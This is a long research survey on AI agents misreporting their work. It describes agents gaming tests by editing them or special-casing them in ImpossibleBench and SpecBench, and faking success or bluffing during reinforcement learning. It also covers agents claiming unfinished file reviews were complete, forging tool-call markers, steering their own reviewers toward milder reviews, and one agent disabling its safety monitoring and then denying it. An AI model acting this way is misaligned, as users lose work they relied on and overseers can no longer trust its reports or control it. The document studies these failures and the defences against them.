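OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that cover too little of the requested feature and so accept incomplete fixes. Human reviewers called this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while OpenAI's agent-assisted review put it at 4.1%. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, so if only 70% of tasks are sound, at least a tenth of all tasks must be both broken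 and passed.

### Agents that pass impossible tests

An agent can also exploit the test itself. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this in *ImpossibleBench* by changing tests so that they contradicted the written task. They either altered one expected answer or added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told agents to follow the written task and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. An agent could pass only by disobeying, so the pass rate should have been zero.

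GPT-5 passed 76% of the larger programming tasks in which one test's expected answer had been altered, but only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems altered the same way. It also passed 54% of the larger tasks with contradictory tests. This is stronger evidence of gaming, because no straightforward program can give two different answers to the same question, whereas an agent that sees one unexpected answer might honestly take the test as a correction to the description. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that detected the tests or caused them to pass falsely.

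The prompt's instructions affected gaming much more on the short problems than on the larger tasks. When the short problems had contradictory tests, GPT-5 gamed 92% of the problems if the prompt told it to pass all tests and 1% if the prompt told it to stop at a faulty test. On the larger tasks, a stricter prompt reduced the rate only from 66% to 54%.

Allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but it raised gaming on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%. In this setup, agents had to keep working for a fixed number of turns. When Zhong and colleagues let them end the task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's gaming rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. In the faking inequality, the flag lowers h, the penalty for an honest failure. The flag had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so it needs testing on each model.

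*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on tasks that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The share of runs in which a model took a shortcut ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Simple changes that made the environment harder to exploit reduced the rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. They did not reduce task success. Models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, so a good result on easy tasks may not carry over to harder ones.

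*SpecBench* (2026) looks for the same problem in long programming projects. Agents can see tests of individual features, while hidden tests use those features in combination, as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. One supposed compiler was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. *SpecBench* treats the gap as a measure of gaming, but honest mistakes must account for some of it, since features that work separately often fail together.

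### Corrupt success

A state check can pass work that reached the right result in a forbidden way. For example, the airline's agent might issue the correct refund but skip the identity check, or tell the passenger that the money will arrive tomorrow when the policy allows ten days. The ledger would still show the correct refund. Cao and colleagues call this "corrupt success". Advani's false successes, by contrast, ended in the wrong state.

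They tested three models on tau-bench's airline and retail calls, running each task four times. A run counted as a clean success only if

U′ = U · I₁ · I₂ · I₃ · I₄ · I₅ · I₆

equalled 1. U is 1 if the benchmark's own check passes. Each of the other terms is 1 if the agent met a requirement: its actions followed the policy, it described the policy correctly, its claims matched its tool calls, it reported data accurately, it respected the customer's wishes and it answered the customer's questions. A single violation makes the product zero.

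| Model and type of call | Passed the benchmark | Also met all six requirements | Share of passes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The extra requirements reversed the ranking of Kimi and Mistral on retail calls. GPT-5's violations included promising an action without making the tool call, while Mistral often invented prices or confirmation numbers.

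GPT-5 was the judge, with access to the policy and the task's correct solution. Human reviewers confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen violations and about 94% to 95% of the 131 corrupt successes on airline calls. They checked only what the judge had flagged, so these figures don't show how many violations it missed. GPT-5 was also judging its own runs, which could have made its results look better than they were.

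The 27–78% range is a poor measure of harm, because one misquoted rule counts as much as an unauthorised refund. Such a rate can also depend heavily on which rules are checked. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring tau2-bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the violations it counted include writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which broke the instructions and probably harmed nobody.

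A firm can turn its most important rules into software checks on the harness's record. For the refund, a program could confirm that the identity check succeeded before the agent called the refund tool. Checking whether the agent explained the policy correctly is harder to do with software and may require a judge model or a person.

### Protecting the tests and reviewing the work

Several safeguards make code checks harder to game, and a firm can combine them.

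| Safeguard | Failure it prevents | Failures it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Agent fits its code to tests it can read | Incomplete or unfair tests; answers known from training |
| Read-only tests | Agent edits or deletes tests | Agent fits its code to the visible tests |
| Tests written before the work | Agent designs a test around its own mistake | Requirements the test writer missed; gaming of visible tests |
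| Human review | Tests pass, but the change is incomplete, breaks other code or is hard to maintain | Overlooked defects; inconsistent decisions; high cost |

In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced successful gaming to almost zero, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss. This worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly gamed tests by editing them, and less well for models that used other methods. *SpecBench* gives agents feedback from visible tests and uses hidden tests to decide whether the work passes, which may be a good compromise. The results of the hidden tests also have to be kept from the agent, because an agent that sees them and can resubmit will gradually learn what the tests require.

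None of these studies isolates the benefit of writing tests before the work. SWE-bench suggests that timing alone isn't enough. Its tests existed long before any agent tried the problems, but some reject correct solutions because developers wrote the tests to check one particular human solution. A test writer who starts from the requirements is less likely to make that mistake.

Human review covers qualities that are hard to test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers (the developers responsible for a project) to review 296 AI-written changes to three projects from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They would not have accepted about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing.

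The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes in the study, although the projects had accepted all of them in the past. METR therefore treated 68% as the maximum, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automated pass rate. Because the maintainers rejected so many previously accepted changes, either human review also produces many false rejections or standards change over time.

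Some rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others were rejected only for poor style. A principal who only wanted a working fix might not count the changes rejected for style as false successes. The agents also had one attempt each and could not respond to comments as a human developer would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may do better.

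FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, turns maintainers' standards into criteria that can be reused for every attempt. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the grading as a mix of hidden tests and a maintainer's list of criteria, including whether the change follows the project's conventions.

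Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) sets stricter criteria and gives a score of zero to any change that fails an essential one, however good the rest is. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 53.3% to 42.8%. The tasks also require changing 89% more lines of code on average, so the stricter criteria may explain only part of the drop.

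Forty hours of preparation makes sense for a benchmark task that many models will attempt, but not for a bug that an agent will fix once. For everyday work, a firm could run hidden tests on every change and have maintainers review a random sample, plus any change whose failure would do serious damage.

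## Training experiments: rewarding the signal and rewarding honest reports

Developers also use hidden tests, database checks and judge models to score a model's attempts in reinforcement learning, where a gap in a check can affect the model's later work too.

### How a false pass becomes a habit

Many recent experiments use GRPO, a training method in which the model attempts the same task several times. The method makes attempts that earn more than the group's average reward more likely and those below it less likely.

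Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task. Two do the work, two fake it, and four end with an honest report that the task is unfinished. The table shows each attempt's reward minus the group's average. A pass earns 1 and anything else earns 0, except in the last column, where an honest report of failure earns 0.5.

| Attempt | Check misses both fakes | Check catches both fakes | Check catches both fakes, honest failure earns 0.5 |
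|---|---|---|---|
| Real work (2) | +0.5 | +0.75 | +0.5 |
| Fake (2) | +0.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Honest failure (4) | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |

When the check misses faked work, training reinforces it as much as real work and makes honest reports of failure less likely. Catching the fakes stops training from reinforcing them, but only the last scheme gives the model a reason to report a failure honestly instead of faking success.

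The easier way of passing also gets more reinforcement overall. If three of four passing attempts are fakes, three-quarters of the reinforcement goes to faking. Once all eight attempts are fakes that pass, every reward equals the average, so this task neither strengthens nor weakens the habit of faking.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that a model could develop a habit of false claims even if it never fakes work in training. If the training tasks are so easy that the model always does the work, a model that has learned to finish tasks looks the same as one that has learned to produce finished-looking reports. The difference appears only when a user assigns something long and tedious. They add that graders may give a lower rating to a report that admits a gap than to one that claims full coverage, in which case training penalises the admission. They offer both as possible explanations for the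 misleading file reviews but did not test them.

### Paying for a claim that no test can confirm

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied when training teaches a model to bluff. In one of their tasks, the model must say whether a short program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and software can confirm the failure. Tests can't prove that a program is correct, so the model is rewarded for answering "correct" without any check.

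Let b be the payment for "correct", r the payment for a valid failing input, and p the chance that the model's input is valid. On a buggy program, the bluff always earns b and the honest answer earns pr on average, so honesty should survive when

pr/b > 1

One of the code models started with p = 0.735, so the reward for a valid failing input had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct". The experiments also covered logic puzzles and school mathematics, with seven combinations of model and task in all. No run above the threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly every time, although in some runs just above it the model bluffed heavily earlier in training.

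Some runs slightly below the threshold also recovered. On one set of logic puzzles, with pr/b at 0.95, honesty fell in all four runs and then rose again to between 68% and 85%. Four control runs rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start, and honesty collapsed in all of them. With the real checker, the model could earn more reward by getting better at producing valid evidence, and this improvement raised p until honesty earned more than dishonesty.

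A reward for the honest answer can also be too large. When pr/b was 3, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Similarly, a developer who rewards admissions of failure too heavily might get agents that report failure on work they had finished or could have finished.

Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with a large reward for honest answers, then reducing it once the model is good at giving them. On harder logic puzzles, this kept honesty at 67% or more in three runs. In runs that used the smaller reward from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to at most 47%. The experiments used small models and deliberately rewarded bluffing, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to commercial training.

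### Training on tests with real gaps

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models using tests with gaps that nobody had planted. MBPP, a public set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and a later project generated about 105 more for each. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of the problems. In five runs, Zhang rewarded the model for passing the original tests, and in five others for passing the larger set.

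Of the programs rewarded for passing the original tests, 2,821 failed the larger set. Zhang audited all of them and concluded that about 48% were definitely wrong. The rest did not clearly contain a bug, so passing one set of tests and failing another is only weak evidence of a false pass.

These errors did little measurable harm. They raised the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the models trained on weak tests scored only 0.20 points lower on new problems when graded with the larger set of tests. The share of false passes didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong programs. Training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the model to look for gaps in the tests. Results were similar for two other families of small models, but each run lasted only 400 steps, and a larger model with more training might find gaps that these missed.

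Other experiments found more damage. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used software policies that allow or block actions such as access to a cloud service. Because these policies are programs, the researchers could calculate the correct reward for every attempt. Training with one over-lenient check produced worse true results than training with the exact reward in every replication run, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs. Training with a second lenient check of a different kind produced even worse results.

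The pattern of a check's errors may explain part of this disagreement. Zhang cites studies in which random errors of up to 15% did little harm because they averaged out, and arithmetic experiments in which systematic false passes could make training collapse. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) held the error rate constant by having the check accept exactly one wrong answer to each of 64 problems, while varying how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Sharing could either suppress or amplify exploitation of the check. The researchers advise developers to find out whether the wrong answers a check accepts are ones the model already tends to give.

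Zhang's method can do this before training, using little compute. It samples 16 solutions to each problem from the untrained model and counts those that pass the weak tests but fail the strong ones. These counts had a correlation of 0.80 with the false passes that training later rewarded.

Judge models can have flaws that only training reveals. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents, used a judge model as part of the reward and found that the agent learned to write increasingly complicated text that made the judge accept bad work. Adding a check on the style of the answer stopped this. The check was a good fix for a known trick, but it doesn't show that the judge would withstand a different one.

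Auditing some of the rewards during training is a more general remedy. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) works out mathematically when training raises the check's score while lowering the share of correct answers. In simple simulations, using audits to correct the training reduced exploitation of the check and increased correctness.

### Tampering with several measurements at once

Even if a developer uses several checks to close the gaps, an agent could learn to interfere with all of them. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) named this problem measurement tampering in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* and built four datasets for studying it. When every measurement looks good, they call the example a real positive if the outcome is good and a fake positive if the outcome is bad.

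In the simplest dataset, short Python programs represent a diamond in a vault. A "robber" and a "protector" each change the vault, and three measurements then test the vault's contents for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond, a hard rock passes the hardness test, and altered code returns false readings for the other two.

The aim was to train a detector to separate real from fake positives without telling it the true outcome. For the vault dataset, it learned from 5,000 simple examples in which tampering could not succeed and 20,000 harder ones, of which 10% were fake positives. One of the better methods used cases where the measurements disagreed, because something must have interfered with at least one of them. The detector could learn what interference looks like from these cases, then search for it where all the measurements agreed.

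On the vault dataset, four methods beat simple baselines. Of the four tasks, the closest to real work was detecting wrong programs that passed all their tests, and none of the new methods did much better than the baselines on it. One reason may be that these programs leave no trace of a failed attempt to tamper. This is a reason for a firm with several completion checks to record each result separately, because a combined pass or fail hides disagreements between the checks.

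Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into the examples by hand instead of training a model to tamper, so their results provide evidence about detection but little evidence about how often training produces tampering.

### Effects beyond the training task

Zhang cites a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which found that a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks can become broadly misaligned, meaning it acts against its developers' intentions in other situations too. The buggy programs in Zhang's own study looked like honest attempts, so they may not have taught the model anything about cheating.

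*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same link. Misalignment rose when a model began to hack its training tasks, but not in runs where the model never learned to. Training with a prompt that presented the hack as acceptable kept misalignment close to its level in the runs without hacking. This suggests the model learns partly from how the training describes its behaviour. Using synthetic documents to teach the model beforehand that the hack was acceptable did not protect it from misalignment, even though it endorsed the idea when questioned.

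Such prompts limit the wider harm but don't stop the false passes, so developers still need to repair the check. Even a repair may not remove the model's learned ability to hack. Zhang describes another experiment, by Beigi and colleagues (2026), in which training with a correct reward lowered the rate of hacking to 3%, but the ability remained.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) proposes a measurement that developers could take during training as an early warning of reward-seeking. In four coding tests, models trained to hack rewards favoured the grader's preferences more than unmodified versions did. The researchers say the method needs further validation.

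Seeing a cheat accepted can also change an agent's behaviour without training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 70% of agents that had seen the system accept a cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Starting a new conversation after a suspected false pass is therefore an easy precaution, but only retraining can change a habit already in the model's weights.

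### Rewarding a separate confession

In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training a model to report honestly on its own behavior. The model first gives its main answer and then writes a "confession" about how it behaved. Training rewards the confession for honesty, separately from the reward for the task.

Suppose a faked task passes its check and earns 1, and a confession the grader considers honest earns another 0.5. If admitting the fake cancelled the task reward, the model would get 0.5 for confessing and at least 1 for concealing. With separate rewards, it keeps the 1 either way. Confessing adds 0.5, while concealing adds 0.5 only if it fools the grader. The separation therefore reduces h, the penalty for admitting failure in the faking inequality, to zero for the confession.

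The drawback is that the fake still earns its full task reward, so training can produce a model that fakes work and then admits it. The confessions are still useful because a developer can read them and repair the check. The repaired check should apply equally to attempts with and without a confession, because training will favour concealment if only the attempts that confess lose reward.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes the confessions as having a low rate of false negatives, meaning cases where the model misbehaved but didn't admit it. It also cites work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted hidden goals in much harder tests. Honesty training may therefore carry over to new situations.

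However, a model can confess only what it recognises. In Advani's service calls, the Qwen3 agent that assumed its action had worked would have had nothing to confess. Neither would an agent that misunderstands the request or misses an error in a tool result. These agents' reports are false but sincere, and only a state check or the customer can expose them.

*Split Personality Training* also points out that training a model to confess changes the same weights it uses for its ordinary work, so honesty training could in theory make it worse at the task. The paper instead puts the honest "persona" in a small set of additional weights and switches them off while the model does the main task, so this training can't change the model's main behaviour or make its ordinary reports more honest.

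Asking for a second report without training the model to be honest may add very little. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested a scenario about hiding an unfinished tool call. The prompt asked for a structured self-report along with the main answer, and the self-report mirrored the answer. The model produced both together, so the self-report was hardly an independent check. The setup differed from the confessions work, which trains the second report and collects it after the answer.

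### Who grades the honesty

The best argument for training honest reports is that they take little compute to produce and can cover work that can't be verified by a state check, such as a legal opinion or a review of 100 files. An agent usually has more information about what it did than anyone else, and it can admit in one sentence that it skipped 40 files. The main objection is that a grader has to decide which reports are honest. If the grader makes mistakes, the model can learn to write reports that are rated as honest but aren't.

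Many graders are judge models. xAI (2026) says it uses a language model to judge the severity of undesirable behaviour in training and lowers the reward accordingly. How well this works depends on the judge. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tested a small monitor with 8 billion parameters, which flagged 48% of honest failures and 35% of honest successes as cheating. Another version flagged 30% and 26%. On a different and much smaller set of runs, a more capable monitor from Google's Gemini family flagged one of 35 honest failures and none of nine successes. Using the small monitor to penalise agents in training would punish many honest failures, and so raise h.

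Basing the penalty on the model's own admissions also risks penalising honest work. *hacktrace* (2026) compared two detectors of cheating while a model learned to program, one that learned from the model's observed behaviour and one that relied on self-report. Late in training, models trained with either detector cheated on about 1% of attempts at held-out problems. But the self-report detector gave honest, passing solutions an average suspicion score of 0.37, compared with 0.01 for the other detector, so honest work lost reward. Models trained with the self-report detector solved 16.8% of held-out problems honestly, compared with 21.5% for those trained with the other, though with only seven pairs of runs this difference could be due to chance.

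Admissions can also be false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a harmless control model that, when asked about its goals, gave a specific and alarming confession that matched nothing its developers had trained into it. A grader that rewards any admission of wrongdoing could encourage false confessions.

Penalising visible signs of cheating can teach a model to hide them. Honesty training is probably safest on tasks where the grader can check the facts, such as which files the agent opened. The hope is that honest reporting carries over to tasks where the grader can't check them, and developers can test this by withholding some kinds of task from training.

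### Honest reporting in system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, includes a test called "Coding Deception", which counts misleading final reports on programming tasks, including false claims of completed actions or checks. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave four times as many misleading reports as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the agent needed a search tool that was unavailable, and Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra.

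OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage it, so the results don't measure the rate of dishonesty in ordinary use. Sol was also a weak starting point, since METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

OpenAI's second measure is closer to real work and uses 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. OpenAI had each model redo the final turn while another model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged low-severity problems, which include overclaiming success, in 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol. False completion claims make up only part of these figures. The monitor also relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Astra's lower rate could therefore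 come partly from less revealing reasoning instead of better behaviour.

Digital Applied (2026) describes a test from Anthropic's June 2026 system card. Each model had to summarise a coding session in which tests failed and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 6.0% for Claude Mythos 5, 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

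This is a large improvement, but Fable 5 also gave misleading reports on about three-quarters of its incomplete reviews in Smyth and colleagues' study. A model can be much better at reporting failures that appear in the session, as in the coding test, than at disclosing work it skipped, as in the file reviews, where nothing failed.

Instructions can also weaken a model's honesty. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than Anthropic's other recent models, because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. A company that tells its agent to always sound positive about results may undo some of the developer's honesty training.

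Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* lists hallucinations as a possible limitation. The term covers false statements of all kinds, so a customer can't tell from the warning how often the model reports unfinished work as done.

Low rates in these tests are harder to interpret when a model realises it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

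Anthropic has the same difficulty. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that awareness of being tested appeared to influence a choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

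## Incidents and user reports from deployed software agents

Agents that recognise a test may behave better in it than in real use, so reports from deployment usefully supplement test results. Most of these reports describe single cases, and some are second-hand.

### Unfinished work reported as finished

When OpenAI released the cloud-based coding agent Codex in May 2025, it acknowledged that Codex had often claimed in early testing to have finished extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as changing code that did not exist (*Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card*, 2025).

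OpenAI trained the model to stop doing this. It altered real coding environments and generated artificial ones so that, for example, a file the task needed was missing. Training penalised the model for producing results that didn't match its actions and rewarded it for admitting that something was missing. Codex then correctly said it couldn't finish in 85% of artificial test cases of this kind, up from 15%. This is a large improvement, but the test, like that of MCAIR's corrections, covered only tasks where admitting failure was right, and it didn't measure the rate on customers' own tasks.

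*Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reports a later case that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described to Fortune. A user gave Claude Code 80 files and told it to go through each one, flag the problems and fix what it could. Claude Code replied that it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but the user looked more closely and found that it had opened only 11. The story is second-hand and doesn't explain how the user checked, but it is credible because Smyth and colleagues saw the same behaviour many times in their controlled file reviews.

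Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects. Opus 4.5 regularly left out parts of large, loosely specified tasks and then claimed to have finished. Asked to reproduce a published paper and run some further tests, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it. It tended to skip parts that were harder or where it was not obvious whether the work had been done. Opus 4.6 was better but still had the problem. The researcher says this usage is unusual and expects far fewer such failures when people work closely with an agent on typical software tasks.

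The researcher also had separate copies of the model review the work, which helped in fairly simple cases. But some write-ups convinced the reviewer that the agent had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look for that exact kind of cheating. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to milder reviews. It would be safer for the principal to write the reviewer's instructions and, where possible, keep the agent's write-up out of the review.

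### A deleted email that was still there

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents their own email accounts, file storage and chat access, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. One researcher emailed a secret to Ash, another person's agent, and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After repeated requests, and with the researcher's approval, it reset its whole email setup and claimed the secret was gone.

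The reset had wiped only the setup on Ash's own machine. Ash's owner opened the mailbox on the email provider's website and saw that the message was still there. The owner also had to reinstall the email software by hand, because Ash had removed its own access to its account.

A state check could have made the same mistake as the agent. If it had searched only Ash's machine for the message, it would have found nothing and wrongly confirmed the deletion. The check has to look for the provider's copy.

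The false claim also spread after Ash wrote about the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Another agent put Ash on a list of offenders for having "accessed and deleted" confidential information, although the deletion had never happened. Shapira and colleagues consider this a distinctive risk of agents, because people and software may base later decisions on a false record of what an agent did.

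In several of the study's other cases, agents also reported that a task was complete when the state of the system contradicted the report. However, the participants were trying to break the agents, and the study was not designed to estimate how often such failures occur.

### Tool markers that a model imitated

TechNewsWorld's *The Safety Feature That Taught an LLM to Lie*, written by the founder of an AI development platform, describes an agent that reported "Done — issue #377 is now closed." The agent had made no tool call, and the issue was still open. The same model worked correctly in short sessions. In long ones, the harness replaced earlier steps with summaries to stay within the limit on how much text the model can process at once. The summaries often described completed actions without any evidence of the tool calls behind them.

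The developers suspected that the model was confusing what it had done with what it had only described, so they added a text marker to each summary listing the tools the model had called. After many such summaries, the model began writing the markers itself without calling any tools. The harness then summarised these false turns along with the real ones, which gave the model more examples to copy. Language models readily continue patterns in the text they are given, so this could happen without retraining or an intent to deceive.

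A marker meant to show that a tool ran is useful only if it is much more likely to appear when the tool ran than when it didn't. Suppose it appears after 99% of real tool calls and in 1% of turns where the model claims an action without making a call. Seeing the marker then multiplies the odds that the tool ran by 99. If the model starts adding the marker to 66% of the false claims, seeing it multiplies the odds by only 1.5, even though the marker looks the same.

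The article recommends relying on the separate channel through which tool calls reach the harness. For example, the harness could number each call and keep the numbers in a log that the model can't edit. A number the model invented would not appear in the log. The harness would also need to confirm that the call concerned issue 377, since the model could otherwise reuse a real number from an earlier call. A genuine record shows only that the tool ran, and the call may have returned an error, so the harness should still read the issue's status from the tracker.

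OpenAI trained Codex to cite its actions with links to the files it changed and the commands it ran. These links are better evidence than text markers because a user can follow them to the recorded output. But the agent chooses what to cite, so the user may also need to check the full log for missing steps.

The TechNewsWorld article covers a single implementation, does not name the model, and gives no counts. Its explanation of the failure is plausible, but the developers do not appear to have tested it by running the same sessions with and without the markers.

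### Evidence that an agent misread

A developer tested browser agents on a practice website where a successful login replaces the "Login" link with a "Logout" link. One agent logged in and correctly noted that the "Logout" link showed it had succeeded. It then clicked that link and logged itself out. The "Login" link reappeared, and the agent cited it in its final report as proof that the login had succeeded.

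The agent need not have meant to deceive anyone. The link it cited was on the page, and it had completed the task one step earlier, before undoing it. A screenshot from that moment would have been genuine but misleading. The developer's software caught the error because it read the page after the agent had stopped and compared it with a condition, set before the run, that the agent never saw.

The developer also tried adding three other links above "Logout". The agent stopped logging itself out, but apparently only because the link was no longer where the agent tended to click. It was no better at recognising that it had finished, so the failure could recur with another page layout.

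Other incidents are harder to explain as misreadings. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had removed a program's safety monitoring and then falsely told the user that it hadn't. The company had no "satisfying explanation" for this behaviour. When hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored rather than stealing the answers, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

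### How people discovered the false claims

Ash's owner looked in a mailbox and the browser developer's software read a web page, so both relied on something other than the agent's account. Asking the agent again is easier and sometimes works. When the researcher at Redwood Research asked the model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. In one of Shapira and colleagues' cases, a researcher asked an agent to list all the emails from a 12-hour period, and it listed six. When asked to cross-check, it listed 18.

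In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, agents repeated their false completion reports every time the researchers asked again. The wording of the question may matter, since asking whether the agent followed the full instructions directs it back to the original request. A follow-up question takes almost no effort and an admission of unfinished work is useful, but a second "yes" adds little evidence that the task is done.

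Some false claims are discovered only because the user gets tired of waiting. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT conversation in which the assistant repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and gave delivery times. The user waited several hours and kept asking for the work. The assistant eventually contradicted its earlier progress reports and admitted that it couldn't do the job.

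OpenAI found this conversation by using judge models to search past chats for users whose mood had worsened and assess whether the assistant had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. The method can search millions of conversations without a list of known failures. However, it will tend to miss users who believe a false report and leave satisfied, just as Intercom's billing can count a customer's silence as a resolution. Sheahan does not say how often assistants fabricated progress.

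### Why cases don't add up to a rate

The number of published cases depends on much more than how often agents make false claims. If agents make N completion claims, a share q of them are false, users notice a share d of the false ones, and a share r of those users publish what they found, the expected number of published cases is

N × q × d × r

Suppose agents make a million claims to have finished a task, and users publish one in a thousand of the false claims they notice. Ten published cases could mean that 1% of claims are false and users notice all of them, or that 5% are false and users notice a fifth. The second is much worse, because 40,000 false claims go unnoticed instead of none.

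The share of failures that users notice also varies with the kind of work. Users can easily tell whether an email is still in a mailbox, but they may never notice that a legal analysis is weak. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent failures that are easy to check. The Redwood researcher had the most trouble with work that is hard to check, which suggests that the missing cases are not a random sample of all failures.

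METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond what it was supposed to do and tried to conceal something. In five, it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. METR believes routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

Of the 44 incidents, 18 are those METR found most interesting in its own evaluations, which had produced more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. This difference may reflect how carefully each company investigates its agents and how much it publishes, so the list can't be used to rank the companies. METR also notes that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

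Customers with enough records can look for patterns themselves. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions. According to Nolan, she concluded that the tool had become "lazy", ending its reasoning early and choosing the easiest actions over the best ones. Anthropic attributed the change to several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. An agent's reliability can change after an update even if the customer's tasks stay the same. But Nolan's account doesn't include a count of false completion claims.

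OpenAI's replay of coding tasks from its own staff comes closer to a rate for real work, but its figures combine overclaiming with other minor problems. An operator could measure the rate of false claims directly by checking a random sample of completion claims against the systems they refer to. If 20 of 400 sampled claims were false, the true rate would probably be between about 3% and 7%. The sample would have to include claims that nobody had complained about, and an expert would need to check work such as legal analysis.

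## Tests of robots and simulated embodied agents

A firm can check a sample of a software agent's completion claims against a mailbox or a payment ledger. Most physical work leaves no such record, so the firm has to check a robot's work with sensors, each of which covers only part of the scene. For example, the robot's arm can block a camera's view, and the image may not show whether a plug is fully in its socket.

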